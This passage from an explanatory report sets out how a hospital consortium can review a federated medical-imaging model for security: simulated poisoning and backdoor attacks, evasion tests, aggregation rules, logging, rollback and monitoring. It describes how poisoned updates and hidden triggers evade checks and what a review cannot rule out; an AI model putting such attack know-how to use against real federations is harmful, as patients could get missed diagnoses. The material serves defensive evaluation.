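These numbers are only illustrations, since neither Article 15 nor the FDA documents supply any. Applying each threshold to every hospital separately matters more than the exact numbers. In Malkani's breast cancer tests, the quiet shift raised the overall score under every rule, by 1.0 to 2.9 points under all but Krum, while the worst-served honest region lost 2.9 to 8.8 points. These figures are rough because the test data contained only 32 deaths, but anyone who looked only at the overall score would have thought the attack improved the model.

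The review should also test the finished model against evasion attacks. This requires no extra training, because the consortium can attack the models from its five clean runs. The attack needs enough steps to reach the full perturbation size, and it should target the whole system, including any filter or detector. Reviewers should count missed tumours and false alarms separately, since an attacker may want to cause only one of them, and should report accuracy on the same scans without the attack.

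### Reading a failed test

Suppose that Hospital D has the lowest accuracy under two of the simulated attacks. The figures below are invented and show its balanced accuracy, averaged over five seeds:

| Attack | Everyone honest | Attacker absent | Under attack | Lost data | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reverses its update | 82% | 70% | 68% | −12 | −2 |
| C flips its labels | 82% | 80% | 71% | −2 | −9 |

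Both attacks bring D to about 70%, but they call for different decisions. When A attacks, the averaging rule limits the damage, leaving D only 2 points below where it would be if A had never joined. A different rule probably wouldn't help much, because D depends on A's data. The consortium can release the model it trained when every hospital was honest, but it should plan for A's departure. It could keep the last good model in use and postpone updates until another large hospital joins.

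The rule fails when C attacks. D would be 9 points better off without C than with C's data mislabelled, which is above the 5-point threshold, so the consortium shouldn't release the model. It can try another valid rule, but must then repeat all 21 runs, since a rule that works against C may fail against A. After several attempts, it also needs new test scans, or it may pick a rule that happens to do well on the old ones.

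A low figure for attack damage doesn't always mean that patients are better off. Malkani's results for an attack by Cleveland, the largest of the four heart-disease hospitals, illustrate this. The figures are percentage points of accuracy at the honest hospitals:

| Centred clipping | Lost data | Attack damage | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | −19.0 | −1.2 | −20.2 |
| Weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −14.2 |

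Unweighted clipping blocked nearly all of the attack, but the honest hospitals lost more accuracy in total than under weighted clipping. If Cleveland left, they would lose 19.0 points under unweighted clipping and 3.1 under weighted clipping. Separating the effect of lost data from the attack damage helps to find the cause of a bad result, but the choice of rule should also depend on each hospital's final accuracy.

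The quiet shift needs a different comparison, and the consortium can use the clean run. In Malkani's version of the attack, the attacker calculates its update from the average of all honest updates, including its own. This puts some of the supposedly missing data back into the training, and it improved the attack's result by up to 24.9 points relative to the hospital's absence.

A backdoor can make a rule fail the review without lowering accuracy. Suppose B plants one and D's accuracy stays at 82%, but the model misses tumours in 60% of scans with the mark, compared with 15% of the same scans in the clean run. That 45-point rise is far above the threshold. The consortium could test other rules, but Malkani's audit gives no guidance on which to try because it didn't include backdoors. If no rule passes, the remaining options are to control the training machines more tightly or to use the model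 only where a doctor reads every scan independently.

### Logs and rollback

If the consortium discovers an attack after releasing a model, it needs to know when the attack began and which earlier model to return to. For each round, the server should record the software version, each hospital's claimed number of scans, the fingerprint and size of each hospital's update, and the new model's accuracy at each hospital. It should also record who approved each release. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and keeping an earlier model ready to use is a simple example.

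Saving the global model and the updates takes little storage. The MRI-to-CT network in Raggio and colleagues' study has about 27 million parameters, or 107 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping the global model and four updates from each of the 20 rounds would take about 11 gigabytes.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because anyone who obtains the stored updates could test whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. To address this, each hospital could keep its own updates encrypted and give the server only the fingerprints. After an incident, an auditor could request an update and check that it matches its fingerprint. Under secure aggregation, a dishonest hospital could log the fingerprint of an honest update and send a different update, unless the protocol links the two.

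Some researchers would keep such records on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite. In *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence*, Bhardwaj and Sumangali (2026) review 26 studies of this and related technologies and list speed and scalability among the unsolved problems. Four hospitals that know each other could get much of the benefit if each signed the day's log and kept a copy. Both methods would preserve a false update just as they preserve any other.

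Rollback works well against a sudden attack. If D's machine was hijacked in round 30, the consortium can restore the model from round 29 and continue without D. It works less well against a member that was dishonest from the beginning, because every saved model may contain that member's backdoor. Further honest training may not erase the backdoor, so the safest option is to exclude the member and start again from the original parameters. Before returning an older model to clinical use, the provider must check that its authorisation still covers that version.

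### Watching the model in use

After release, each hospital should track its own accuracy, but confirmed diagnoses may take weeks or months to arrive, so it should also track the share of scans that the model marks as tumours, which is available immediately. Suppose D's model reads 40 scans a month and normally marks a quarter of them. An alarm set to go off at four or fewer marked scans in a month would do so by chance about once every 62 months. If all four hospitals used a similar alarm, they would have a false alarm about every 15 months, which is rare enough to investigate each one.

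An alarm could have an innocent cause, such as a new scanner. The hospital can first run a fixed set of old scans through the installed model. If the outputs have changed, the model or its software has changed. If they haven't, the cause is more likely to be the new scans or the patients.

Hospitals should also record how often doctors disagree with the model and keep the doctors' independent diagnoses. If they use the model's answers as labels in the next round of training, a poisoned model's mistakes can carry over to the next model. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn.

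### What a passed review can't rule out

Reviewers can test only for backdoors they think of. Even a 3 × 3 pattern of black or white pixels has 512 versions and can go in 9,604 places on a 100 × 100 pixel scan, which makes 4.9 million possible triggers, without counting grey levels, larger shapes or natural features such as a surgical clip. Software can search for small patterns that change the model's answer on many scans, but it will miss other kinds of trigger. Checking accuracy separately for patients with clips, implants or visible markers would catch some natural triggers.

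Even a perfect test result for a known trigger also leaves some uncertainty. If a hospital has 50 tumour scans and the model reads all of them correctly with the mark added, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. That could be enough for a fraudster who can choose among many scans.

The simulated attackers are honest hospitals following a script, so the review measures what certain attacks would do, not whether any member intends to attack. A real attacker may know the plan and design an attack that the plan doesn't cover. With four hospitals, the review also can't establish safety against two attackers working together.

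### What real federations have published

No working medical federation seems to have published a security review as complete as this one. Raggio and colleagues write that the developers of earlier federated systems for translating one type of medical image into another did not explicitly evaluate security, because they treated privacy as inherent to federated learning.

Their own study, with 24 training runs that poison each centre in turn, comes closest to the plan above. It also tests privacy attacks, which the 21-run plan leaves out, but it has no runs with a centre absent. When the largest centre trained on pure noise, the model became less accurate at the outside test centre, even with median aggregation. Some of that drop may come from losing the largest centre's 29 patients, but measuring how much would require a run without them.

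Platform developers have published more about everyday operation. Wei and colleagues present FedEYE, a platform for eye hospitals, as an example of why a federation needs procedures for admitting sites, tracing updates, checking quality and validating the model locally. These procedures overlap with the admission, logging and monitoring steps in the review, but they don't show how the platform would handle a hostile member or how accurate a model would have to be before release.

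Wei and colleagues also call for privacy audits and clear responsibility for monitoring before hospitals use such models routinely. If a federation published its thresholds, its failed tests and the decisions that followed, other consortia could copy its approach. The federation could leave out the names of the hospitals that did the most damage when simulated as attackers, and any weakness it hadn't yet fixed.
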